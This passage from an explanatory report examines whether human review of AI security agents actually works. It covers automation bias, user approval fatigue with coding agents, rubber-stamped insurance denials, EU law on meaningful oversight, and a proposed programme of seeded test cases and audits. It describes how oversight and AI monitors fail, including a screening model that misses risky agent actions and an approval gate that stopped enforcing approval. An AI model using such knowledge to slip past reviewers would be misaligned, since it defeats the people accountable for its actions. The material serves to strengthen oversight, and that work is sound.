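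A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI coding assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

Software can discourage refusal by making it slower than approval. Suppose approval takes one click, while refusal requires a written reason, a new priority level and a call to a colleague, which together take 20 minutes. An analyst who refuses ten recommendations would spend more than half of the 6.4 hours she has for alerts on those refusals. Even though nobody has told her to approve, she can finish her queue only by approving most recommendations.

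The approval scheme of Fatouros and colleagues requires a recorded reason for approving the most serious actions, so approval is no longer the easier choice. For medium-impact actions it requires only a countersignature, so approval could still be easier than rejection.

A senior officer who signs a summary can approve thousands of decisions at once without properly reviewing them. At the SOC that receives 2,000 alerts a day, a quarterly report would cover about 169,000 automatic closures. The report could truthfully describe more than 99.9% of them as correct, even though about 90 were missed attacks.

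The officer decides whether the software should keep closing alerts on its present settings. The officer can judge this without reading individual cases, but needs a report that gives an estimate of the miss rate, the number of closed alerts that someone re-examined, and a list of changes to the model. The approval involves no judgement if the officer would have signed whatever the report contained.

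### Why experts stop checking

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of experiments on this problem in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the situation requires. Automation bias means accepting the system's output in place of one's own checking, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning, as when an analyst misses an intrusion because no tool raised an alert. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when an analyst approves a closure that the system wrongly recommended.

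Parasuraman and Manzey explain both mainly by attention. People who have several tasks take attention away from the one that seems to need it least. In one set of laboratory studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed many of the system's failures, but caught most when monitoring was their only task. They also missed more failures when the system had been consistently reliable than when its reliability varied.

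An analyst may therefore stop checking a good agent because other cases are waiting and her experience suggests that they need her attention more. In the 2,000-alert example, one automatic closure in 1,882 is wrong. An analyst who reviewed 100 closures a shift would find a wrong one about once in 19 shifts, and all her other checks would confirm that the agent was right. Parasuraman and Manzey describe how each time someone skips a check and nothing bad happens, skipping the next one seems safer. This experience is especially misleading in a SOC, because an analyst who approves a wrong closure may never learn of it.

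Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. Expertise helps people recognise errors but doesn't make them look for them. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested professional airline pilots in a simulator whose automated display falsely reported an engine fire. The other instruments showed no fire, yet every pilot who received the message shut down the engine. Many later remembered seeing other signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown.

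Parasuraman and Manzey discuss people who inspected information that contradicted a machine's advice and still followed the advice, apparently because they didn't take in what they saw. A log entry showing that an analyst opened the evidence therefore doesn't prove that she weighed it.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, but one of the underlying experiments gives a slightly more hopeful result. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A warning may make an analyst more sceptical of the advice she sees, but it doesn't give her more time or show her an attack the software didn't report. The study also found that two-person crews were as likely to make these errors as people working alone, so requiring a second signature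 doesn't necessarily make oversight more effective.

Most of this research took place in simulated cockpits and control rooms, long before LLMs. An LLM supplies a fluent explanation for its verdict, which the older systems generally didn't. The explanation could help an analyst find an error or make her less inclined to look for one, and the older experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

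### How often users approve an agent's requests

An AI coding agent can ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file, much as a SOC agent might ask before isolating a computer. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. Anthropic attributes part of the problem to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

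The figure fits that diagnosis but doesn't prove it. If 93% of the requests were acceptable, a perfectly careful user would approve 93%. If only 2 requests in 1,000 were harmful, a user who refused both would have almost the same approval rate as one who accepted both. To tell whether people are judging the requests, one has to know how often they approve harmful ones.

Anthropic responded by having a second model screen the agent's actions and block risky ones. In its own test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had asked for, the screening missed 17%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in interrupting its users less often, though it did publish the miss rate. Whether the change improves safety depends on how many of those actions users would have approved themselves.

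In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that many of them moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

That delegates authority openly, and it may protect users better than a stream of approval requests nobody reads. But the interruption rates don't show whether users stopped the right actions. A programmer also watches an agent work on a project she knows, while an analyst may face a queue of unrelated cases from unfamiliar departments.

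### The Cigna doctors

A case from health insurance shows that a person can sign off on a decision without judging it. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 investigation by the US news organisation ProPublica with The Capitol Forum, describes a system called PxDx used by the insurer Cigna. PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it. When they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

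A former Cigna doctor said of this process, "We literally click and submit." According to internal records that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One of them denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

Nearly all the denials must have gone through without anyone reading the patient's file, even if doctors spent longer than the average on some claims. Spending two minutes on just one claim in every 100 would have used up all the recorded time.

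Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, relatively low-cost procedures, that the reviews don't deny patients care because they happen after treatment, and that the system uses simple sorting technology rather than AI. These points are relevant to how much harm the denials did and how complicated the software was, but they don't explain how a doctor could exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds.

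The doctors' signatures made Cigna's software rule look like a series of medical decisions. If Cigna had announced that software automatically denied claims with mismatched codes, patients and regulators could have challenged the rule itself, and some states' laws might have prohibited it.

The comparison with a SOC has limits. Cigna's patients received a denial and could appeal, whereas nobody is notified when a security alert is wrongly closed. Cigna also saved money on each denial. A company gains nothing from missing an attack, though it spends less on analysts if they review alerts quickly.

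### Green's argument that oversight rules can make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that they share two faults. They expect people to catch the algorithm's errors, although the evidence suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably. They also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. That person also gets the blame when something goes wrong.

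The economist Johannes Walter said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea" because they assume that a human check removes the need to worry about the AI.

Whether weak review does harm depends on what the organisation would have done without it. Suppose letting software close alerts adds 20 missed attacks a year, and hurried reviewers catch half of them. If the company would have automated anyway, the reviewers prevent ten missed attacks. But if the board agreed to automatic closure only because a person would approve each one, the promise of review has led to ten extra missed attacks. Green's argument applies to the second case, and a board that has never seen the reviewers' catch rate can't tell how many extra attacks are being missed.

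The best reply is that Green's evidence counts only against having a person check individual decisions, and that better forms of oversight exist. Gaube and colleagues describe at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct or stop individual outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and change the system, and compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. A SOC analyst who can't spot one wrong closure among hundreds might still notice, from a month of data, that the software closes almost every alert about payroll downloads.

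Gaube and colleagues also define effectiveness by whether oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that definition, a signature that changes nothing isn't effective oversight, and an organisation can't use it to justify a flawed system. This answers Green in principle, but a company can still claim oversight that it has never measured. Gaube and colleagues accept that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet well understood, and that people may be unable to provide it in some situations.

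Green's first claim is also too strong for SOCs if it means that reviewers add nothing, since analysts in the Microsoft trial still caught about half of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. Keeping reviewers can therefore be justified despite Green's criticism, but only where someone has measured what they catch.

Green proposes something similar for government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and show evidence that people can supervise it as proposed. The public could then review the plan and reject it. A private SOC has no such democratic process, but its board can demand the same evidence before accepting human approval as a safeguard.

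### When an alert leads to action against an employee

Some alerts concern a company's own staff. If software classifies a payroll administrator's download as theft and her employer dismisses her, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may apply. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

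Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. Where an employer relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Blocking an account for an hour probably isn't significant enough to fall under Article 22, but dismissal is.

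In *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), the Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, said that a company can't escape Article 22's limits on "solely" automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". If any signature counted as human involvement, a company could easily avoid those limits. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must review it and consider all the relevant data. If a person routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated.

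These guidelines cover information, competence and authority, three of the five conditions for a real judgement. They imply a fourth, time, because nobody can consider all the relevant data on a suspected theft in 40 seconds. An HR manager who expects trouble for contradicting the security team may lack real authority to change the decision.

In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice considered scores that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated and lenders used when deciding on loans. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a SOC's risk score for an employee might be an automated decision if the HR department draws strongly on it, even though a manager signs the dismissal letter. No ruling described here has tested that analogy.

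The UK has since put the idea into statute. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it.

Article 22 covers only a small part of the rubber-stamping problem in a SOC, because it protects the people a decision is about. When an analyst wrongly approves closing an alert about a real attack, the company has usually made no significant decision about an identifiable person. Customers may lose their data, but they would have to rely on other rules, such as the GDPR's requirement to keep personal data secure.

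### Whether SOC approval tiers implement Article 14

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight more directly. Fatouros and colleagues write that their three classes of approval "map directly" to the oversight requirement in Article 14. In *CyberAId*, a paper on a wider security platform for financial firms, Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026) describe their tiers and decision records as "directly implementing" that requirement.

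Neither claim accounts for the scope of Article 14, which applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Many SOC tools probably don't qualify.

#### Network defence

Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, is the closest to a SOC's work. It covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55, an explanatory passage, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*).

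The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, describe a safety component as one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, such as a fire alarm controller in a data centre. Their examples of systems outside point 2 include a tool that helps detect unauthorised access and a decoy system that neutralises attacks in real time. Responding automatically to an attack therefore doesn't in itself make a security tool high-risk.

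The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guide also classifies AI that monitors an energy grid's networks for intrusions as not high-risk. In that example, the tool alerts security staff and operates independently of the technology that controls the physical grid. A tool that could also shut down grid equipment to prevent physical damage would be harder to classify, since its purpose might no longer be only cybersecurity.

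Fatouros and colleagues designed their systems for financial firms, and banking isn't one of the sectors in point 2. Annex III does cover AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets prices for life and health insurance, but those uses are largely unrelated to defending a bank's network. An ordinary triage agent in a bank's SOC is therefore unlikely to be high-risk under these provisions.

#### Monitoring employees

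A tool that looks for insider threats needs more care. Point 4 of Annex III covers AI intended to monitor or evaluate workers' performance or behaviour. The Commission's draft gives employee risk profiling as an example, but excludes systems that an employer uses only to protect property and company assets.

Suppose a SOC scores each employee's activity to detect stolen accounts and data theft. As long as only the security team uses the scores, and only for that purpose, the exclusion probably applies. If HR starts using them in appraisals, the company is no longer using the system exclusively to protect its assets. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties. *CyberAId* includes an agent that compares behaviour with established baselines to find insider threats, so whether the exclusion applies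 matters more for that agent than for triage.

According to the European Commission's draft, human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and a provider can't remove a system from the high-risk category just by requiring a person to take part or sign off. The draft also covers employment decisions that a person formally makes while relying significantly on the AI's output. Systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, unless they profile people.

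The European Commission's *Employment* guide gives an example close to rubber-stamping, in which a ride-hailing platform uses AI to set drivers' pay. Humans formally oversee the system, but in practice the algorithm determines the pay, and appeals rarely change the result. The Commission classes the system as high-risk.

#### What Article 14 asks for

Even for a high-risk system, approval tiers would meet only part of the oversight requirement. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* guide requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The table compares what overseers must be able to do with what the approval tiers contribute.

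| What Article 14 requires overseers to be able to do | What the approval classes contribute |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits | Nothing by themselves |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Nothing by themselves, and an approver who sees the recommendation first may be more exposed to it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Little, though the evidence references in the wider design help |
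| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A chance to refuse serious actions, but not the automatic ones before they happen |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | A pause before some actions, but no general stop |

The claim about records is weaker still. Article 14 contains no duty to keep logs, which Article 12 covers. A complete log can help an investigator, but Dina's approval would look the same in it as Anna's.

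Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a system could satisfy it even if some actions run automatically, without approval. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Naming an approver for a tier doesn't establish that the person has any of these.

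Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but on that subject it requires only that the system's design enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency. Parasuraman and Manzey found a similar remedy insufficient, so a provider that just added a warning to the screen would probably change little. Regulators have grounds to ask for more because the article also requires effective oversight more broadly, including suitable interfaces.

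The Act's strictest oversight rule applies to some systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Separate checks matter because pairs of people in the automation experiments did no better than individuals. The Act imposes no such rule on SOC tools.

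None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation. A company that scores its employees' behaviour for security purposes therefore has until December 2027 to decide whether HR may see the scores and, if so, to prepare for the duties.

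## How to test whether human oversight works

Even if a law requires competent reviewers, only a test can show whether they would reject a wrong decision. The figures a security operations center (SOC) already collects are a poor substitute for such a test.

### Agreement rates and approval logs

The easiest figure to collect is how often analysts agree with the software. Suppose Anna, who checks the evidence, and Dina, who doesn't, each review 2,000 alerts that the software recommends closing. In each set, 10 alerts are real attacks.

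| Reviewer | Attacks she keeps open, of 10 | Harmless alerts she keeps open, of 1,990 | Agreement with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 9 | 10 | 99.05% |
| Dina, approving everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Dina, refusing one closure in 100 at random | 0.1 on average | 19.9 on average | 99% |

Anna's and Dina's agreement rates differ by less than one percentage point, although Anna stops nine attacks and Dina stops none. If a manager sets a target for refusals, Dina can meet it without reading anything, and her record will then look like Anna's.

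Ghanem proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. This is true only over enough cases, because in the 2,000-alert example, a careful analyst who reviews 100 closures will usually find none to override.

A better measure of oversight separates the cases where the machine was right from those where it was wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about online listings, counts four outcomes: following right advice, overriding right advice, following wrong advice and overriding wrong advice. A SOC can't count these outcomes from its approval log, because the log doesn't record which closures were wrong.

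Agreement with the AI also doesn't show whether a person relied on it or reached the same view independently. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes an alternative measure, the switch fraction, which is how often people replace their first answer with the AI's. Calculating it requires a record of the first answer, and a high fraction is a problem only if the AI's advice was wrong.

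A complete approval log is even weaker evidence that human oversight works. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a study of controls for robots, an approval gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval. But the experiment generated the approvals at random, so, as the paper acknowledges, it tested the gate rather than anyone's judgement.

### How to run a seeded-case programme

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer that the SOC adds to the normal queue without warning. No study cited here followed a working SOC that uses seeded cases, so the steps below are a proposal.

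1. **Choose the error.** The SOC picks errors that reviewers are there to catch, such as closing an alert because of a travel booking for the wrong week. Past incidents and exercises with friendly attackers supply realistic examples. The SOC also prepares harmless cases of similar difficulty.
2. **Build the evidence.** The team creates the sign-ins, downloads and other records that an analyst would search for, using test accounts that look real. It attaches a wrong verdict with a believable explanation, as in the Microsoft trial. An experienced analyst who doesn't know the answer then tries the case with the normal tools and time. If she can't solve it, the team repairs or discards it.
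3. **Hide it.** The case enters through the usual detection tools, at varied hours. Only a few people have the answers, which they keep outside the ticket system. The SOC doesn't reuse a case, because colleagues talk.
4. **Protect real work.** Containment commands reach only test accounts and computers. A coordinator reveals the test as soon as the analyst records a decision, before anyone wakes the senior officer or notifies a regulator. The coordinator suspends seeding during a real incident and keeps the cases out of the software's training data.
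5. **Score it.** The SOC decides in advance what counts as a catch, for instance refusing the closure and citing the record that reveals the attack. It also counts refusals of the harmless cases, since someone who refused everything would catch every attack.

Some seeded cases should leave evidence out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested AI systems on them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper. People may be better at noticing omissions than these systems were, but a SOC should test this by planting, for example, a summary that leaves out a failed search. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which a SOC could do with the harmless cases in its test. We also don't know how closely Litvak's planted errors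 resemble real ones, and the same would be true of a SOC's seeded cases.

Planting too many test cases can distort the result. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists change their threshold for reporting an abnormality when their reading list contains more cancers than usual. One planted attack makes little difference among 118 flagged alerts that already include 19 real attacks, but it doubles the number of attacks among 1,882 closed alerts that include only one.

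The main cost is the work of building cases. If each one takes half a day, 30 cases take an experienced analyst three weeks.

### How much 30 cases can show

Suppose analysts catch 14 of 30 seeded attacks, or about 47%. The 95% interval, the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from roughly 30% to 64%. The team has clearly fallen short if the accountable officer requires 70%, but 30 attacks are too few to tell whether it meets a requirement of 50%. Narrowing the interval to about five points either side would take around 380 attacks, or more than a year at one a day.

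The results are too imprecise to rank individuals. With six analysts, each would judge about five cases, and someone who caught four might be no better than someone who caught two. Ranking would also give analysts a reason to look for signs of a test instead of an attack. The results are more useful for finding out whether the team lacks time, information or training.

The interval also assumes that the 30 cases are unrelated. If ten analysts each judge the same three cases, one badly built case affects ten answers. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that a planted-defect result in AI code review disappeared after a correction for related cases. A SOC should therefore use many different cases rather than collect many answers about a few.

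### Auditing closed alerts

Seeded cases contain only the attacks their designers thought of. A SOC can look for others by having analysts re-examine a random sample of the alerts its software closed.

Suppose reviewers re-examine 300 alerts that the software closed and find no attack. The true rate of wrong closures could still be about 1%, based on the common shortcut of dividing three by the sample size. At 1,882 closures a day, that is about 19 wrong closures daily. The SOC in this example receives only 20 attack alerts a day, so a clean audit can barely rule out software that misses nearly all of them. Software that misses one a day would pass the audit about 85% of the time.

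At 15 minutes per alert, those 300 checks take 75 hours. To show with the same confidence that the software misses fewer than two attacks a day, auditors would need to check about 2,800 alerts without finding an attack, which would take roughly 700 hours. Even these figures assume that the auditors recognise every attack they see.

Auditors can find more errors by concentrating on risky closures. These might include closures of alerts about payroll or administrator accounts, closures made soon after a model update, and closures where the agent's searches found nothing. Agents in the ALERT-BENCH tests often dismissed attacks after empty searches. If half of the wrong closures were among the 94 riskiest each day, auditors who checked 30 of those would find a wrong closure about every six days, compared with every two months if they chose 30 from all closures.

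The SOC still needs some random checks, because it may be wrong about which closures are risky and intruders can learn to look ordinary. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates the value of checking cases the AI doesn't flag. In its simulation of errors in US food-assistance payments, when the AI flagged only 60% of detectable errors, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to their target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number to 25.

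Seeded attacks can test the software as well as the reviewers if they enter at the start of the process without a prepared verdict. If the software escalates all 30 of them, its true miss rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 10%, or two missed attacks a day at this SOC. This limit is much tighter than the 19 a day from 300 random checks, because every seeded case is an attack. But it applies only to the kinds of attack the SOC planted. A SOC therefore needs seeded attacks to measure detection, risk-based audits to find likely errors, and random audits to look for errors that nobody expected.

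### The coincident-failure ratio

A reviewer may catch most planted attacks and still miss the ones that the machine misses. Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, described earlier for pairs of models, can also measure this for a person:

Ratio = reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors ÷ reviewer's miss rate on independently planted errors

The machine's own errors are attacks that it actually cleared and that the SOC found through audits, exercises or incidents. People choose the independently planted attacks without regard to what the machine gets wrong. If an analyst misses 50% of the machine's errors and 20% of the planted attacks, the ratio of the two miss rates is 2.5.

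- **Above 1:** the reviewer is worse at catching the machine's errors than other errors, so review adds less protection than the planted cases suggest.
- **At 1:** the reviewer does equally well on both, as one would expect if the machine's errors and the reviewer's were unrelated.
- **Below 1:** the reviewer is especially good at catching what the machine misses.

The SOC has to report the ratio together with the catch rate, because a ratio of 1 doesn't mean the review is good. Dina approves everything, so she misses 100% of both groups and scores exactly 1.

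Both groups should also appear with the same kind of "harmless" verdict. Otherwise the ratio could reflect what reviewers saw on the screen instead of how difficult the attacks were. Ghanem expects the ratio to rise when reviewers see the machine's verdict before making their own judgement, but nobody has tested this in a SOC.

Small samples are a problem here too. Suppose analysts miss 7 of 15 real machine errors and 8 of 30 planted ones. The ratio of the two miss rates is 1.75, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.9, so the result is compatible with no shared weakness. Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of fault and a new measurement after every model change, which would require more cases.

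Studies in other fields suggest that people sometimes catch a machine's real errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined child-welfare hotline workers who had received some wrongly calculated risk scores. The workers overrode the faulty scores more often than the sound ones, even though many overrides required a supervisor's approval.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared how second readers responded to wrong first readings by an AI and by a person. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the wrong reading came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), because the better correction of errors didn't make up for the AI's larger number of false alarms.

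### Asking for a judgement before showing the verdict

If reviewers perform poorly, the best-studied remedy is for the SOC to have them judge a case before they see the machine's answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested different ways of presenting AI advice with 199 people recruited online. Participants had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a pictured meal, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. In one design, they were asked to decide before seeing the advice. In another, they saw it only if they requested it, and in a third, they saw it after a 30-second delay.

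When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using these three designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. But they identified the right ingredient only 27% of the time, compared with 49% for people with no AI. Across all questions, the three designs did not improve on showing the advice immediately. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best helped them resist wrong advice.

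Ghanem cites this experiment to support having people make their own judgement before they see the AI's verdict, but only one of the three designs required this. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three, so the result doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's findings at once, while others recorded their own first. Those who recorded their own first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their first answers, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording their own findings first didn't lengthen the task.

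Other results are also mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they made their own judgement first, but also a study that found no significant difference in accuracy. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), a study of writing tasks, having people write their own answer first didn't offset the effect of wrong AI output.

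A SOC could show analysts the agent's evidence but hide its conclusion. *ContextBuddy* (2025) describes an alert-investigation tool that presents evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending one. The paper warns that delaying a recommendation can lead experienced analysts to rely on the AI too little.

Hiding the AI's verdict can be difficult. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists could see in their worklist whether the AI had classified an examination as normal, and some used this to choose which software to read it with. In a SOC, the order of the queue or a priority label could reveal the verdict in the same way.

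Having analysts judge an alert before they see the software's verdict seems worthwhile when wrongly closing the alert would do serious harm. Requiring this for every alert would lose much of the time the software saves, and analysts would probably reject more good advice. The SOC should therefore measure how often analysts reject correct verdicts as well as wrong ones.

### Reasons, rotation and practice

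*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends, among other remedies, requiring reviewers to give reasons when they agree with a machine as well as when they disagree. Approval would then no longer be the easier choice, but the book doesn't test the remedy. Giving reasons for 118 alerts a day would take about four hours at two minutes each, and analysts could paste the same sentence each time.

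Asking analysts a specific question may work better than giving them an empty text box. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of getting 214 people to think about AI-written plans for writing tasks. Drawing attention to a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not add mental effort, although users considered another design more helpful. A SOC that already asks analysts for the record supporting a closure could also ask what must be true for the closure to be correct.

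Rotating analysts between reviewing the software's decisions and other work might help because attention declines during monitoring, but none of the studies cited here tests this in a SOC. Each rotation also requires a handover and may replace someone who knows the department with someone who doesn't. A SOC can compare how many seeded cases analysts catch early and late in a review period before deciding how often to rotate them.

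Practice without AI takes a few hours of analysts' time a day, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial leaves it uncertain whether this preserves their skills. But it can help explain poor reviews. If analysts catch 80% of seeded attacks unaided but only 50% when they see the software's verdict, the verdict is probably misleading them. If they catch 50% either way, they more likely need training, time or better evidence.

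### Testing the senior layer

A useful report to the accountable officer might contain:

| What the officer receives | Example | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded attacks caught, with the interval | 14 of 30, or roughly 30% to 64% | Whether reviewers need more time or better evidence |
| Audit results, with what they can't rule out | No attacks in 300 closures, but up to 19 a day possible | Whether the software may keep closing alerts alone |
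| Cases beyond the team's capacity | 40 alerts that waited past their deadline | Whether to add staff or reduce the workload |
| Model changes | A vendor's update that nobody has tested | Whether to suspend automatic closure |

The officer should set the consequences before seeing the results. For example, the rule could be that the software must stop closing payroll alerts if the whole confidence interval for the catch rate on seeded cases falls below 70%. Catching 14 of 30 seeded cases would trigger that rule. An auditor could then check whether the closures stopped.

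The auditor should check the running system as well as meeting minutes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends following an action from approval to its lasting effect, and deliberately causing the failures an approval gate is supposed to handle. The author's own gate failed this test because it stopped enforcing approval when a required program was missing.

Suppose an officer has cut the limit on automatic lockouts from 100 an hour to 20. The auditor can compare the software's settings before and after the decision, then trigger 21 lockouts on test accounts within an hour to see whether the last one waits for approval. Disconnecting the approval service would show whether other actions that need approval also wait. If the officer refused an action, the auditor can check that nobody carried it out another way.

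As with an analyst, a year without refusals could mean that an officer checked every request and found it sound, or that the officer approved requests without checking. To test this, an auditor could, with the board's permission, submit a deliberately flawed request to widen the action envelope, supported only by tests of a model that the vendor has since replaced. An officer who reads the evidence should refuse or ask for new tests. The auditor would withdraw the request before any approval took effect.

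Exercises can test decisions that rarely arise. The SOC might call the senior officer at 3 a.m. with incomplete evidence and a simulated request to shut down payroll. It can record how long it takes to reach someone with authority, whether that person asks about the missing evidence, and how long the shutdown would take once approved. Ghanem recommends logging such drills and the time needed to stop the system.

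Exercises should cover the decisions reserved for senior people, such as whether to pay a ransom, which Colonial Pipeline's plan did not settle. Exercises take up executives' time, and a drill that actually stops a system interrupts the business. None of the studies cited here measures whether exercises improve later decisions.

### Protecting the oversight process

Attackers have reason to target the people who can stop an attack. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines oversight as a system that needs its own security. Attackers might mislead a reviewer with altered evidence, use her stolen password, bribe or threaten her, or cut off her access to the tools. The paper identifies possible threats but doesn't measure how often they occur.

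A security operations center can apply its ordinary security measures to human oversight. Reviewers need strong sign-in checks, and neither they nor the software should be able to alter the record of their decisions. If the senior officer receives an urgent request to widen the software's powers, they should first confirm it through a separate channel, such as by calling a known number.

The testing programme needs protection too. Its results show which attacks reviewers tend to miss, and someone who could change the list of seeded cases might pass off a real attack as a test. Two people should therefore approve each entry on the list in advance. Before telling an analyst that a case was a test, the coordinator should confirm that the activity matches the planned case and affected only test accounts.
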